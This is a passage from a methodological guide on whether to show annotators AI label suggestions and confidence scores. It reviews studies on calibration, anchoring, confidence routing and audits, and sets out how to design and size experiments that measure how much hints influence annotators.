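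Isotonic regression needs only the final scores. It replaces each score with the accuracy observed among checked items with similar scores, but never gives a higher score a lower replacement. Suppose two groups contain the same number of checked items, and the model was right on 70% of those it scored at 80–85% and 66% of those it scored at 85–90%. Both groups would get a corrected score of 68%. This method can correct more complicated errors than temperature scaling, but it needs more checked labels. With either method, the project should test the corrected scores on items it did not use to fit them.

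Correcting confidence scores doesn't always make them reliable enough to show. *RadAnnotate* (Shetty, Goldman and Filkov, 2026) applied isotonic regression to a system that marks findings in radiology reports. For findings that were definitely present, the expected calibration error fell from 6.8 to 3.4 percentage points. For uncertain findings it fell from 35 to 20 points, which is still too high for the scores to be much use to an annotator. A project with similar results could show scores for definite findings and withhold them for uncertain ones.

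Correcting Jev's empathy scores would not make them useful. An accurate score would be close to 38% for nearly every dialogue, so the project should not show annotators an empathy score at all.

### Percentages, frequencies, bands and words

Confidence is usually shown as a percentage, but there is little evidence for this choice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten questions each from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Everyone saw ChatGPT-5's answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. People who saw only the model's answer were right 48.5% of the time, and those who also saw its probability for each option were right 47% of the time. The people shown probabilities accepted fewer of the model's right answers (55%, against 62.5%) and corrected more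 of its wrong ones (35%, against 27.5%), so the percentages seem to have made them less inclined to follow the model in general. With 20 people in each group, these differences could also be due to chance.

On LSAT questions, the group that saw the model's written reasoning did best, answering 72.5% correctly, which was better than the model alone. But in a similar experiment with visual puzzles, written reasoning gave no significant benefit over the answer alone, and people who saw it corrected only 16% of the model's errors. Reasoning may have helped more on the LSAT because people can check an argument about a text by rereading the text.

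A confidence score of 80% can also be shown as a frequency, such as "right 8 times in 10". *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) tested both formats in a skin cancer screening task. Calibrated scores helped people adjust how much they relied on the model when shown as frequencies, but calibration alone was not enough. Perhaps people who read "8 times in 10" also think of the 2 times the model is wrong. A frequency is also a factual claim about the model's record, so a project should use one only if its own check supports the number.

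A band such as "low" or "high" suits scores that are too coarse to justify an exact percentage. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested one in an experiment with 479 Mechanical Turk workers, who predicted whether students would pass a class. Two groups saw a model's prediction and had 25 seconds to answer when its confidence was below 75%, and 10 seconds otherwise. One of them also saw the word "low" or "high". When the model was wrong and its confidence was low, workers who saw the word were right 43.8% of the time, against 37.5% in the other group. Workers who saw no model prediction were right on 61.8% of the same cases, so the band recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 61.9% with the band and 61.0% without it.

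The researchers did find a significant benefit on those low-confidence errors, but they compared the group that saw the band with three other groups combined, two of which had different time limits. Jain's raters also over-relied on a model whose scores were marked "low" on the screen. A band might work better if the instructions state how often the model is right in each band.

Verbal hedges can have a large effect if they appear when the AI is wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, 210 people judged whether an AI had picked the puzzle piece that its partner's instruction meant. Most of them could not see the piece. Those who read the AI's usual message accepted 78% of its wrong choices. When the message described the piece precisely and also expressed uncertainty if the choice was wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong choices and 74% of the right ones.

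But the researchers placed the hedges on choices they knew were wrong, which no annotation project can do. When they instead placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which was only weakly related to its errors, people did not make better decisions. The fall from 78% to 36% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a project should expect.

A model may also express different levels of confidence in words and in numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on scenarios in which it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words and in 80% when it gave a number. A project that displays words should check the accuracy of the words, since a check on the numbers may not apply to them.

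### Highlighting the uncertain parts

One score for a whole answer doesn't show where a mistake might be. Cues on individual parts of the answer could, but they can also make the whole answer look more trustworthy.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people each answered eight hard medical questions with help from the language model GPT-4o-mini, which got four right and four wrong. All participants saw the same model answers and could follow links or search the web to check them. One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and supporting or opposing arguments, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

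| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Only the word-level shading significantly raised agreement with the model, by about six percentage points whether the model was right or wrong. People were therefore no better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The scores for whole answers and for arguments significantly lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

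The diagram also led people to check less, which matters for annotation. Those who saw it clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and they searched the web less. They may have taken the diagram as a sign that someone had already done the checking.

Villavicencio and colleagues varied more than the level of detail, so their experiment can't establish that word-level detail itself makes people agree more. They calculated the word-level scores from token probabilities but got the others by asking the model, and the three displays looked quite different. A word can also have a low token probability because the model could have used a synonym, and a false statement can consist entirely of predictable words. A reader who sees shading on a few harmless words may therefore assume the unshaded words have been confirmed.

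Highlighting worked better in a study of image annotation. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 120 crowd workers each reviewed 15 images of street scenes and corrected the boxes a model had drawn around cars, pedestrians and other objects. Half the workers saw box borders coloured by the model's uncertainty about each box's position, from blue for low to red for high. The researchers had first corrected the uncertainty estimates with isotonic regression, separately for each type of object and each side of the box.

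They measured quality by dividing the area that a worker's box shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered. The model's own boxes averaged 86.9%. Workers without colours raised the average to 88.3%, and workers with colours to 89.0% (p = .03). Workers with colours were also faster, at 24.8 seconds per image compared with 26.7, but this difference was not significant once the analysis allowed for variation between workers (p = .086). The gain in quality from colours came mainly from the harder images. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the model's original boxes, the gain was no longer significant across all images (p = .136), but it remained significant on the medium and difficult ones (p = .04).

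The colours led workers to adjust uncertain boxes more often. Without them, workers tended to adjust boxes that were already well placed and leave the uncertain ones alone. A confidence cue suits this task better than it suits assigning a single toxicity label, because workers must divide their attention among several boxes in an image, and a person who looks closely at a misplaced box can usually see where it should go. Looking closely at an ambiguous comment may not help an annotator decide how to label it.

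Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues warn that annotators may stop inspecting the blue boxes. Workers who saw colours adjusted low-uncertainty boxes less often than those who didn't, even though their instructions were to verify every box. This saves time if the uncertainty estimates are accurate, but otherwise it leaves errors in the labels. The researchers suggest explicitly asking annotators to review some low-uncertainty boxes and tracking how often they correct them. This check would still miss objects that the model failed to detect, because those have no border to colour.

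### Hint first, own answer first, or hint on request

Showing the hint with the item is the simplest design, but the annotator then reads the item knowing the model's answer. The project therefore has no record of how they would have labeled the item without the hint.

One proposed remedy is to give people more time. Rastogi and colleagues tested this in an earlier experiment with 47 workers, using the same student predictions. The workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each prediction and saw the model's answer from the start. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct model prediction. Workers disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Each extra second raised disagreement by an estimated one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8, so the effect could be very small.

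More time did not remove the effect of the hint. In the larger experiment, workers without a model had 25 seconds per case, and the confidence-based groups had the same time on low-confidence cases. The gap between 61.8% and 37.5% when the model was wrong was therefore not due to a difference in time.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to calling this anchoring. Rastogi and colleagues told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice cases to match, but its real accuracy on the larger test was about 60%. A worker who believed the 85% figure had good reason to follow the model. Collins also points out that the groups that followed fewer wrong predictions followed fewer right ones too, so overall accuracy was about the same.

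The objection is fair, so a project should not advertise an accuracy figure that comes from easier or different items. But when annotators rely on the model, even reasonably, their labels are not independent of it, and extra time won't change that.

Asking annotators for their own answer before showing the hint produces a blind label, which stays in the data even if they later change their answer. This label can also be used to measure the hint's influence. Asking first also means that annotators have to read the item before they see a hint they could defer to.

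People still use hints that appear after they have answered, though often less than they should. In another of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve up to 16 visual puzzles each. For each puzzle, people chose an answer, then could change it after seeing a model's answer and again after seeing an explanation of the model's answer. Their accuracy was 37.0% at first, 49.8% after the model's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, but the explanation significantly raised their confidence.

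The screen showed the model's accuracy as about 76%, so people could have gained much more by switching to its answer more often. Those who were surer of their first answer switched less, and the odds of adopting a conflicting model answer fell by about 42% with each extra point on a five-point confidence scale. Committing to an answer first may itself have made people reluctant to change it, but the study can't show this because it had no group that saw the model's answer first. Whatever its cause, this reluctance does little harm unless annotators are less accurate than the model, in which case it does a lot.

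*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Duolingo, the language-learning company, that used this order. Without seeing any model output, annotators labelled short sentences in 11 languages for what they revealed about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. A senior expert then reviewed a selection of the cases where a language model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

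Comparing the labels with the model's output helped find omissions. The company's older labels were rarely wrong when they marked a sentence as revealing an attribute, but for most attributes they missed many of the sentences that did, often around half. The model identified some of these, including an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" The true rate of omissions was probably lower, because the researchers oversampled disagreements and had changed the guidelines since the original labelling. The model also made mistakes, such as marking the speaker as a parent because the sentence mentioned somebody's mother. Gao and colleagues did not test showing the hint first, so they could not measure how much influence their design prevented.

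This design requires annotators to do the full work on every item. The second look need not add much time, because the project can limit it to items where the model disagrees with the first answer. Suppose 10,000 comments take 30 seconds each, the model disagrees with 15% of the first answers, and a second look takes 20 seconds. The first answers take about 83 hours and the second looks add about 8, or 10%. Showing hints first might save more time than that, but it might also save none, since Schroeder's annotators were slower with suggestions than without them. If only disagreements get a second look, nobody revisits the items where the annotator and the model made the same mistake.

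A first answer is useful only if the annotator makes a serious attempt. Annotators who know that a hint is coming may click anything to reach it, so quality checks and bonuses should apply to the first answer as well as the final one. Annotators should also see the whole item before they answer, since guessing early without the text made workers in Eickhoff's study less accurate.

A third design shows the hint only when the annotator presses a button. This saves time on easy items, and the project can use the requests to see which items people found hard. But annotators who are confidently wrong have no reason to press the button. Some labels will also be made with the hint and others without it, with the hints concentrated on the hard items, so the project has to log every request. None of the experiments above tested this design, so a project that chooses it should run its own comparison.

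### Warning annotators about the model

A warning about anchoring takes almost no effort to add, but the one direct test suggests that it has little effect. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had six analysts mark which of 13 topics appeared in passages from school improvement plans. Each analyst worked on some plans without help, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and an instruction to be sceptical of them because of anchoring.

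The analysts agreed with the model on 54.6% of the labels without help, 73.4% with suggestions, and 71.4% with suggestions and the warning. So the warning removed about two of the 19 points that the suggestions had added. Agreement between analysts followed the same pattern, with a kappa of 0.57 without help, 0.71 with suggestions, and 0.69 with suggestions and the warning.

The analysts worked fastest after the warning, at 90 words per minute, compared with 74 without help and 71 with suggestions but no warning. Akter and colleagues think this may mean the analysts were still relying on the model. But the plans with the warning always came last, so practice explains the speed at least as well. The experiment had only six analysts, so it also can't rule out a moderate benefit from the warning. Still, Jain's raters read warnings too, and they over-relied. A project can include a warning, but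 it shouldn't count on one to keep the labels independent.

### Hiding the score and using it to route items

A project can keep the score hidden and use it to send uncertain items to people, who label them blind. Jain and colleagues got a modest gain in accuracy this way.

In Cohen and colleagues' second puzzle experiment, twenty people who saw the model's probabilities got 60.5% of the puzzles right. The researchers later calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if they had accepted the model's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next one, and kept the person's answer otherwise. Using the scores to choose between answers was therefore more accurate than only showing them, although the calculation used answers from people who had already seen the hints.

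RadAnnotate, the radiology system built by Shetty and colleagues, is a detailed example of the procedure. It marks phrases in chest reports as anatomy, a finding that is present, a finding that is absent, or an uncertain finding. The researchers used one half of their test data to choose a confidence threshold for each type and the other half to measure the results. They scored the system's output as

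$$\text{match score} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{extra} + \text{missed}}$$

where "extra" counts phrases that the system marked and the experts did not, and "missed" counts the reverse.

In the strict version, the thresholds were 0.74 for anatomy, 0.91 for present findings and 0.95 for absent findings. No threshold gave acceptable results for uncertain findings, so the plan was to send every report containing one to a person. The results list a threshold of zero for uncertain findings, which would let them all through, so a project copying the method should follow the plan instead. The system accepted a report automatically if at least 95% of its marked phrases passed their thresholds.

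It accepted 140 of 255 reports, with a match score of 0.92. The other 115 scored 0.77, so the thresholds separated easier reports from harder ones. At two minutes per report, reviewing only those 115 cuts expert time by 55%, from 510 minutes to 230.

These minutes are an assumption and are probably too high. The 255 "reports" appear to be single sentences, because the researchers had split 100 test reports into 511 sentences and used half of them here. Those sentences amount to about 50 full reports, which would take an expert about 100 minutes at the same two minutes each.

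The 55% saving still holds if experts can label sentences one at a time. If they need the whole report, all of it goes to an expert when even one sentence is doubtful. With five sentences per report, each passing 55% of the time independently of the others, only about 5% of reports would pass ($0.55^5$). Doubtful sentences probably cluster in the same reports, so the share that passes should be higher, but the saving would still be well below 55%.

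The greater danger of routing is that nobody sees the model's confident errors. With a match score of 0.92, about 8 in every 100 phrases marked by the system or the experts are wrong or missing, and these errors go straight into the data. Many are probably omissions, which a threshold can't catch because a phrase the system never marked has no score. At the 0.91 threshold, 98% of the findings that RadAnnotate marked as present were correct, but it found only 76% of those the experts marked.

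Poor calibration can make this much worse. If a project had used a 90% threshold with Jev on 1,000 empathy dialogues, it would have accepted about 780 labels, about 480 of them wrong. Annotators would have worked only on the other 220 dialogues, so they would have had no chance to notice these errors.

Correcting the scores before routing makes the routing more cautious. When Shetty and colleagues did this with their most permissive thresholds, the system accepted 20% fewer reports, and the match score of the accepted reports rose from 0.865 to 0.890.

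A project also needs a permanent audit of the labels it accepts automatically. If it accepts 10,000 and has people label a random 500 of them blind, an error rate of 8% will produce about 40 errors in the sample, and the estimated rate will be accurate to within about 2.4 percentage points. The project should calculate the error rate separately for each label and stop automatically accepting any label whose rate is too high. In tasks like RadAnnotate's, the auditors should mark the text from scratch, because checking only the phrases the system marked would miss any it left out.

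## Designing a study that can detect the influence

An audit shows how many labels are wrong, but not how far a hint changed them, because that depends on what the annotators would have answered without it. If annotators agree with the model on 85% of comments, they might have agreed on 84% without the hint, or on only 60%. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between job applicants. When the simulated AI was severely biased, their choices matched its picks about 90% of the time. That figure is evidence of influence only because people also chose without suggestions, and those choices showed little bias.

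### Five groups of annotators

A full study of confidence scores needs five groups, all labelling the same items:

- The blind group sees no hint.
- The label group sees the model's label, such as "Model: toxic".
- The score group sees "Model confidence: 87%" but not the model's answer.
- The true-score group sees the label and the model's real score.
- The altered-score group sees the label and a score that the researchers have changed at random.

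Researchers should assign annotators to groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance. Each comparison then answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Label group with blind group | The effect of seeing the model's answer |
| Score group with blind group | The effect of knowing how sure the model is, without knowing its answer |
| True-score group with label group | The effect of adding the model's real scores to the display |
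| High with low scores in the altered-score group | The effect of the number itself |

Annotators in the score group don't see the model's answer, so they can't copy it, but they might reread a comment when the score is low. The score can also change how much people rely on an answer they don't see. Zhang and colleagues let some workers hand a question to the model without seeing its prediction. The score affected these workers' trust in the model in much the same way as it affected the trust of workers who saw the prediction.

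Few projects would use a display like this, so the score group is the first to drop if money is short. A project that only wants to know whether to add its real scores to the labels it already shows needs only the label and true-score groups, plus a blind group to measure how much either display influences annotators.

### Changing the number on the same item

The true-score group alone can't isolate the effect of showing the score, because each comment always appears with the same score. Comments scored 95% tend to be clear, and comments scored 60% tend to be ambiguous. Suppose blind annotators agree with the model on 90% of the clear comments and 65% of the ambiguous ones, and the true-score group agrees on 93% and 66%. The true-score group's agreement is 27 points higher on the clear comments than on the ambiguous ones, but the blind group's is 25 points higher too.

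Subtracting the blind labels leaves an effect of three points on clear comments and one point on ambiguous ones. (Subtracting the label group's answers would also remove the effect of the label.) This difference doesn't establish that 95% influences annotators more than 60% does, because people might be easier to sway on clear comments, whatever number they see. To test this, the study has to show some annotators 95% and others 60% for the same comment and label. Any difference beyond chance must then come from the number.

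Vaccaro and Waldo made this kind of change to scores from COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Their participants read 40 short profiles of people arrested in Florida, rated each person's risk, and said whether the person would reoffend within two years. The researchers lowered every displayed score by three points for one group, stopping at 0, and raised every score by three points for the other, stopping at 10. The average rating was 3.88 in the group with lowered scores and 5.96 in the group with raised scores (p < .0001). The two displayed scores for a defendant differed by at most six points, so people's ratings moved by more than a third of that difference.

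Their earlier experiment, with 225 Mechanical Turk workers, only compared people who saw the real scores with people who didn't. Accuracy was 51.0% with the scores and 54.2% without them, which was not a significant difference. This result alone could not rule out an influence, because accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, if about as many become wrong as become right.

The COMPAS number was the software's answer, whereas a confidence score indicates how far to trust an answer. The participants also saw scores that had all moved in the same direction, so they may have adjusted how they used the whole scale. An annotation study can avoid this by keeping the model's label fixed and drawing the confidence score separately for each annotator and item. For example, one annotator would see "toxic, 60%" on the first comment and "toxic, 95%" on the second, and another would see the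 reverse.

The researchers should balance high and low confidence scores within each label. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, high confidence made people less willing to accept an accusation, so it could have opposite effects on "toxic" and "not toxic" labels. The statistical test should therefore allow for an effect in either direction.

If every score is random, annotators may notice that the scores are useless and stop reading them. The study would then underestimate the influence of real scores. A reasonable compromise is to show real scores on most items and altered scores on perhaps one in five.

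Researchers can instead give each group scores that are wrong in a consistent way. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared overconfident, underconfident and well-calibrated models. Underconfident scores were linked to greater neglect of the model's advice, which reduced the gain in accuracy. This design suits researchers who want to know how much harm poor calibration would do. It is less suited to measuring the effect of a score on a single item, because people's reactions also depend on the other scores they have seen.

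Researchers can also vary the confidence score without inventing one. Token probabilities and repeated sampling often give different scores for the same answer, so researchers can choose at random which of the two each annotator sees. The two scores will differ greatly on only some items, so the results will apply mainly to those.

### Separate groups or mixed items

In a separate-groups design, each annotator works under only one condition. Schroeder and colleagues used this design in their experiment with themes in community conversations. Each annotator labelled 20 of the 200 excerpts. Each excerpt had five annotators per condition, so each condition required 50 people.

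Each annotator also answered two easy check questions, chosen because nearly everyone in a trial run had agreed on the answers. Annotators failed 11.6% of these checks. The failure rate did not differ significantly between annotators with and without suggestions, even though the suggestions had clearly changed the labels. Easy checks can catch people who aren't reading, but they can't show whether careful readers are deferring to the model.

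The alternative is to give each annotator some items with hints and some without. This needs fewer people, because comparing each annotator with themselves cancels out differences between strict and lenient annotators. But the hints' influence can carry over to items without them. After 50 hinted comments, an annotator may have learned the model's threshold for toxicity and apply it to a comment without a hint. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people's confidence stayed closer to the model's even after the model was removed. If carry-over moves the "blind" labels towards the model's, the measured effect of the hint will be too small.

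Putting all the blind items first solves this problem, but annotators may be more practised or more tired by the time they reach the hinted items. A comparison group that does both halves blind would show how much answers change from practice or fatigue alone.

*Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation* (Subramanya, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) tested the same people in three conditions. Participants judged a model's ratings of how engaged people in videos looked. They first saw the real ratings. In the other two conditions, they saw ratings that the researchers had distorted, or real ratings with a false warning that the model had performed badly in the past. The 29 people who completed all three conditions corrected the real ratings more after the warning than at the start, but if they had already seen the distorted ratings, they had good reason to distrust the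 model without the warning. Using a separate group for each condition would have shown whether the warning caused the increase. Another group that saw no model ratings would have shown how people rated the videos on their own.

For most projects, it is safer to use separate groups of annotators when comparing labels made with and without confidence scores. Giving each annotator both conditions is less risky when comparing scores altered to be high with scores altered to be low, because every annotator sees scores anyway.

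### Blind answer first, or hint from the start

In a blind-first study, annotators label an item before seeing the model's confidence score and can then change their label, so researchers can see exactly which labels changed. If one group sees the scores and a separate group doesn't, researchers can estimate how many labels the scores changed but not which ones.

Blind-first studies need more items than they seem to, because an annotator who already agrees with the model has no reason to switch. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the analysis of when people adopted the model's answer covered only the 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from the model's.

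Annotators may also change an answer just because they get a second look at the item. To measure this, researchers can leave the model's confidence score off the second screen for a random set of items and count how many answers change anyway.

More seriously, a blind-first study measures the effect of a hint shown after annotators have answered, when they may be reluctant to change their answer. The study should therefore use the same order as the real project. If annotators on the project will see hints from the start, the study should mainly compare a group that sees them from the start with a separate blind group.

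### Planting wrong hints

When a hint is right, an annotator who checks it and an annotator who copies it give the same label. A study needs wrong hints to tell these annotators apart, and a good model may not produce enough wrong hints.

In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 21 students into three groups to label tweets about pandemic measures. One group had no suggestions, one had suggestions from a fixed model, and one had suggestions from a model that was retrained as they worked. Each student's batch included 60 tweets that experts had already labelled, placed at random positions. On these tweets, students without suggestions were right 71% of the time, compared with 91% for students with the fixed model.

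The fixed model's suggestions were right on 97% of the 60 tweets, so each student saw only about two wrong suggestions. A student who accepted every suggestion without reading would have scored 97%. The model did so well because the tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to build it. On tweets held back from training, it was right only 68% of the time.

In one study, students accepted suggestions at a steady rate of about 72%, and the researchers concluded partly from this that the students had stayed critical. But a steady rate doesn't show whether the suggestions they accepted were right. To test that, a study needs enough items with wrong suggestions, and none of its test items should come from the model's training data.

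The share of wrong hints should be close to the model's real error rate, because annotators who keep finding mistakes become more careful. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, an annotator has to label 200 items to see 20 wrong hints. At 30 seconds each, that takes an hour and 40 minutes. If that is too long, recruiting more annotators and showing each one fewer wrong hints is better than raising the error rate to 50%.

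The best wrong hints are the model's own mistakes on items whose correct labels are known. Invented mistakes are often too easy to spot, or easy to spot in some places and invisible in others. Subramanya et al. changed each engagement rating $x$ to $|100 - x|$, so the size of the error depended entirely on the original rating. A rating of 90 became 10, which is an obvious mistake, while 55 became 45 and 50 didn't change.

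If a study includes wrong model labels only at low confidence scores, it can't measure how annotators respond to confident mistakes, which they are probably least likely to check. These mistakes are rare when a model is calibrated. It is wrong on only five in 100 labels that it scores at 95%, so an annotator would need to see about 400 such labels to meet 20 mistakes. Researchers can add wrong labels at 95%, but adding many would teach annotators to ignore high scores. Showing each annotator only two or three, and using many annotators, lets researchers study confident mistakes without this effect. If each wrong label appears with a high score for half the annotators and a low score for the rest, researchers can also measure how much the score matters when the model is wrong.

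Presenting an invented label or score as the model's own is deceptive, but showing people a model's real mistakes is not, provided the instructions say that the model can be wrong. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the value of the research justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. The code also requires researchers to explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and to let participants withdraw their data. Waiting until the end of data collection makes sense on a crowd-work platform, where workers may talk to each other. Subramanya's team doesn't report telling participants that the warning about the model was false.

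In paid production work, the project team should also ensure that planted errors don't unfairly lower anyone's pay or rating, and keep the resulting labels out of the final dataset.

### A worked case: checking emissions figures

Survey researchers studied this problem before AI models began suggesting labels. They often sort people's written answers into standard codes and have a second person check the result. In dependent verification, the checker sees the original code and tends to miss errors, while in independent verification the checker works without seeing it. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports that independent verification misses fewer errors, but costs more, is harder to run and still isn't free of mistakes. Annotators do dependent verification when they review a model's label and independent verification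 when they label an item without seeing the model's label.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; not the Beck from the study of German tweets) reports a large experiment based on this idea. Its three predictions came from the earlier work: people avoid effort, rely on first impressions, and are swayed by how they feel about the source of a suggestion.

In one study, 2,784 Prolific workers checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, one at a time, with a line such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 covers those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions. The researchers had written the figures by hand, without a working AI, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made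 on the same task.

They varied three things:

- For half the workers, the figures for the first three tables were all correct. For the other half, they were all wrong.
- Half the workers had to type the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. The others only had to mark it.
- Half the workers could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Crossing the three factors made eight groups of about 350 workers and let each comparison use every worker. To test the bonus, for example, the researchers could compare the roughly 1,400 workers who were offered it with those who weren't. The results come from the last seven tables, which were the same for everyone and appeared in random order. Four of these tables had wrong figures.

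Workers caught 82% of figures with typos, such as two digits mixed up, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. In one table, the figure was correct, but workers needed to know two ways of measuring Scope 2 emissions to see why, and only 21% judged it correctly.

These rates come from very few tables, so some of the differences may be due to the tables and not the type of error. Still, they show that the choice of planted errors can reverse a study's conclusion. People would have seemed good at catching a model's mistakes if the only planted errors had been misspelt figures, and bad at it if they had all been rule-based.

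### Attitudes, bonuses and first impressions

A week before the task, the researchers surveyed 3,187 people about their attitudes to AI, and 1,230 of them later checked the tables. Workers with more favourable attitudes rejected fewer correct figures, but they missed more wrong ones and were less accurate overall. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the paper, reports a regression in which workers at or above the median for favourable attitudes had about 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong figure than workers below it.

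The researchers didn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about sceptical people may explain the difference. According to the paper's abstract, attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance, but in the thesis's regression, time spent on the task and some demographic differences had larger coefficients. A study of hints should measure attitudes before the task begins, since the task might change them.

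The bonus had no significant effect on any of the main measures. It may have been too small, or workers may not have expected to finish in the top 10%. Starting with three wrong figures made no significant difference either. Nobody told these workers that the first three figures were wrong, so some may not have noticed. Early errors could still have an effect in a longer task, or in one where workers learn the right answers.

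### Three accounts of the same result

Having to type a correction is a small burden, but it gives workers a reason to press "correct". What it did to accuracy depends on which part of the research one reads:

- According to the abstract of the published version of *Bias in the Loop*, workers who had to type the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. It doesn't mention the effect on accuracy, but a reader would probably assume that accuracy fell.
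- In the simple comparison of the two groups, accuracy was slightly higher when workers had to type a correction, at 68% against 66% (p = .028).
- In the regression, which adjusts for other differences between workers, accuracy did not change significantly.

The results are compatible. Workers who had to type a correction marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and the two effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out. In the thesis's regression, the fall in wrongly rejected figures is clear (p < .001), while the rise in missed errors is not significant. Because the regression includes interactions between the factors, these estimates apply to workers who had no bonus and saw correct figures at the start.

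The balance would change with the quality of the hints. Four of the seven figures were wrong, a much higher share than most projects would tolerate. If 95% of the hints were right, discouraging corrections could easily raise accuracy while leaving most of the model's mistakes uncorrected. A study should therefore report how often people accept wrong hints separately from how often they reject right ones.

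The experiment also lacked a blind group, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge. Workers accepted 69% of the figures that broke the rules, but without that baseline we can't tell how much of this was over-reliance. Workers also saw no confidence scores, so the experiment is a useful model for planting errors and crossing factors, but not for testing scores. Comparing high and low scores would require a fourth factor.

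### How many annotators to recruit

Suppose blind annotators choose the model's wrong label on 25% of the items it gets wrong, and the project wants to detect a rise to 35% among annotators who see the hint. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

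Here $p_1$ is 0.25 and $p_2$ is 0.35. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With unrounded values, the answer is about 326.

Judgements by the same annotator are not independent, because someone who accepts one wrong hint is more likely to accept another. If each annotator judges $m$ such items and the correlation between their judgements is $\rho$, the total has to be multiplied by

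$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 20 items per annotator and a correlation of 0.1 between judgements by the same annotator, the design effect is 2.9. Each group therefore needs about 945 judgements, or 48 annotators. The 20 items include only those with wrong hints, so each annotator will also have to label many items with correct hints.

| Wrong hints per annotator | Multiply by | Annotators per group |
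|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 92 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 62 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 48 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 39 |

Going from 20 to 50 wrong hints reduces the requirement by only nine annotators per group, because each person's extra answers mostly repeat the information in their first 20. With a correlation of 0.1, the study needs at least 33 annotators per group, however many items it uses. With a correlation of 0.2, it needs 79 per group for 20 items, so a small trial to estimate the correlation would be useful first.

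Smaller effects require much larger samples. Detecting a rise from 25% to 30% requires about 1,250 independent judgements per group, or 181 annotators with 20 wrong hints each. Adding a score to a label is likely to have a smaller effect than showing a hint at all, so a study large enough to detect the effect of a hint may be far too small to detect the effect of the score.

Varying the score at random within each annotator's set of items requires fewer annotators. Each person sees both high and low scores, so their general tendency to accept hints cancels out of the comparison. The sample-size factor falls from 2.9 to about $1 - \rho$, or 0.9. To detect the same ten-point difference between high and low scores, a study needs about 293 judgements at each level. If each annotator sees ten wrong hints with high scores and ten with low scores, 30 annotators are enough in total. The study will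 need more if people differ a lot in how they respond to scores.

The number of different comments matters too. If all 48 annotators in each group label the same 20 comments on which the model's hint is wrong, researchers learn a lot about those 20 comments but much less about the model's mistakes in general. Drawing each annotator's 20 from a pool of 120 such comments gives eight judgements per comment in each group, without adding annotators. The blind and hinted groups should use the same pool.

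### What to fix in advance and what to record

Preregistration means publishing the plan of a study before collecting the data. It stops researchers from choosing whichever comparison happens to look best. Schroeder and colleagues had predicted in advance that suggestions would make annotators faster, so readers can see that the prediction failed. For a study of hints, the plan should state:

- the main comparison and the main outcome, such as the share of wrong labels that annotators accept
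- the number of annotators and items, and when recruitment will stop
- how the researchers will choose wrong hints and altered scores
- the statistical model, including how it handles repeated answers from one annotator and repeated use of one item
- any comparisons between types of annotator, label or confidence level
- the rules for excluding annotators

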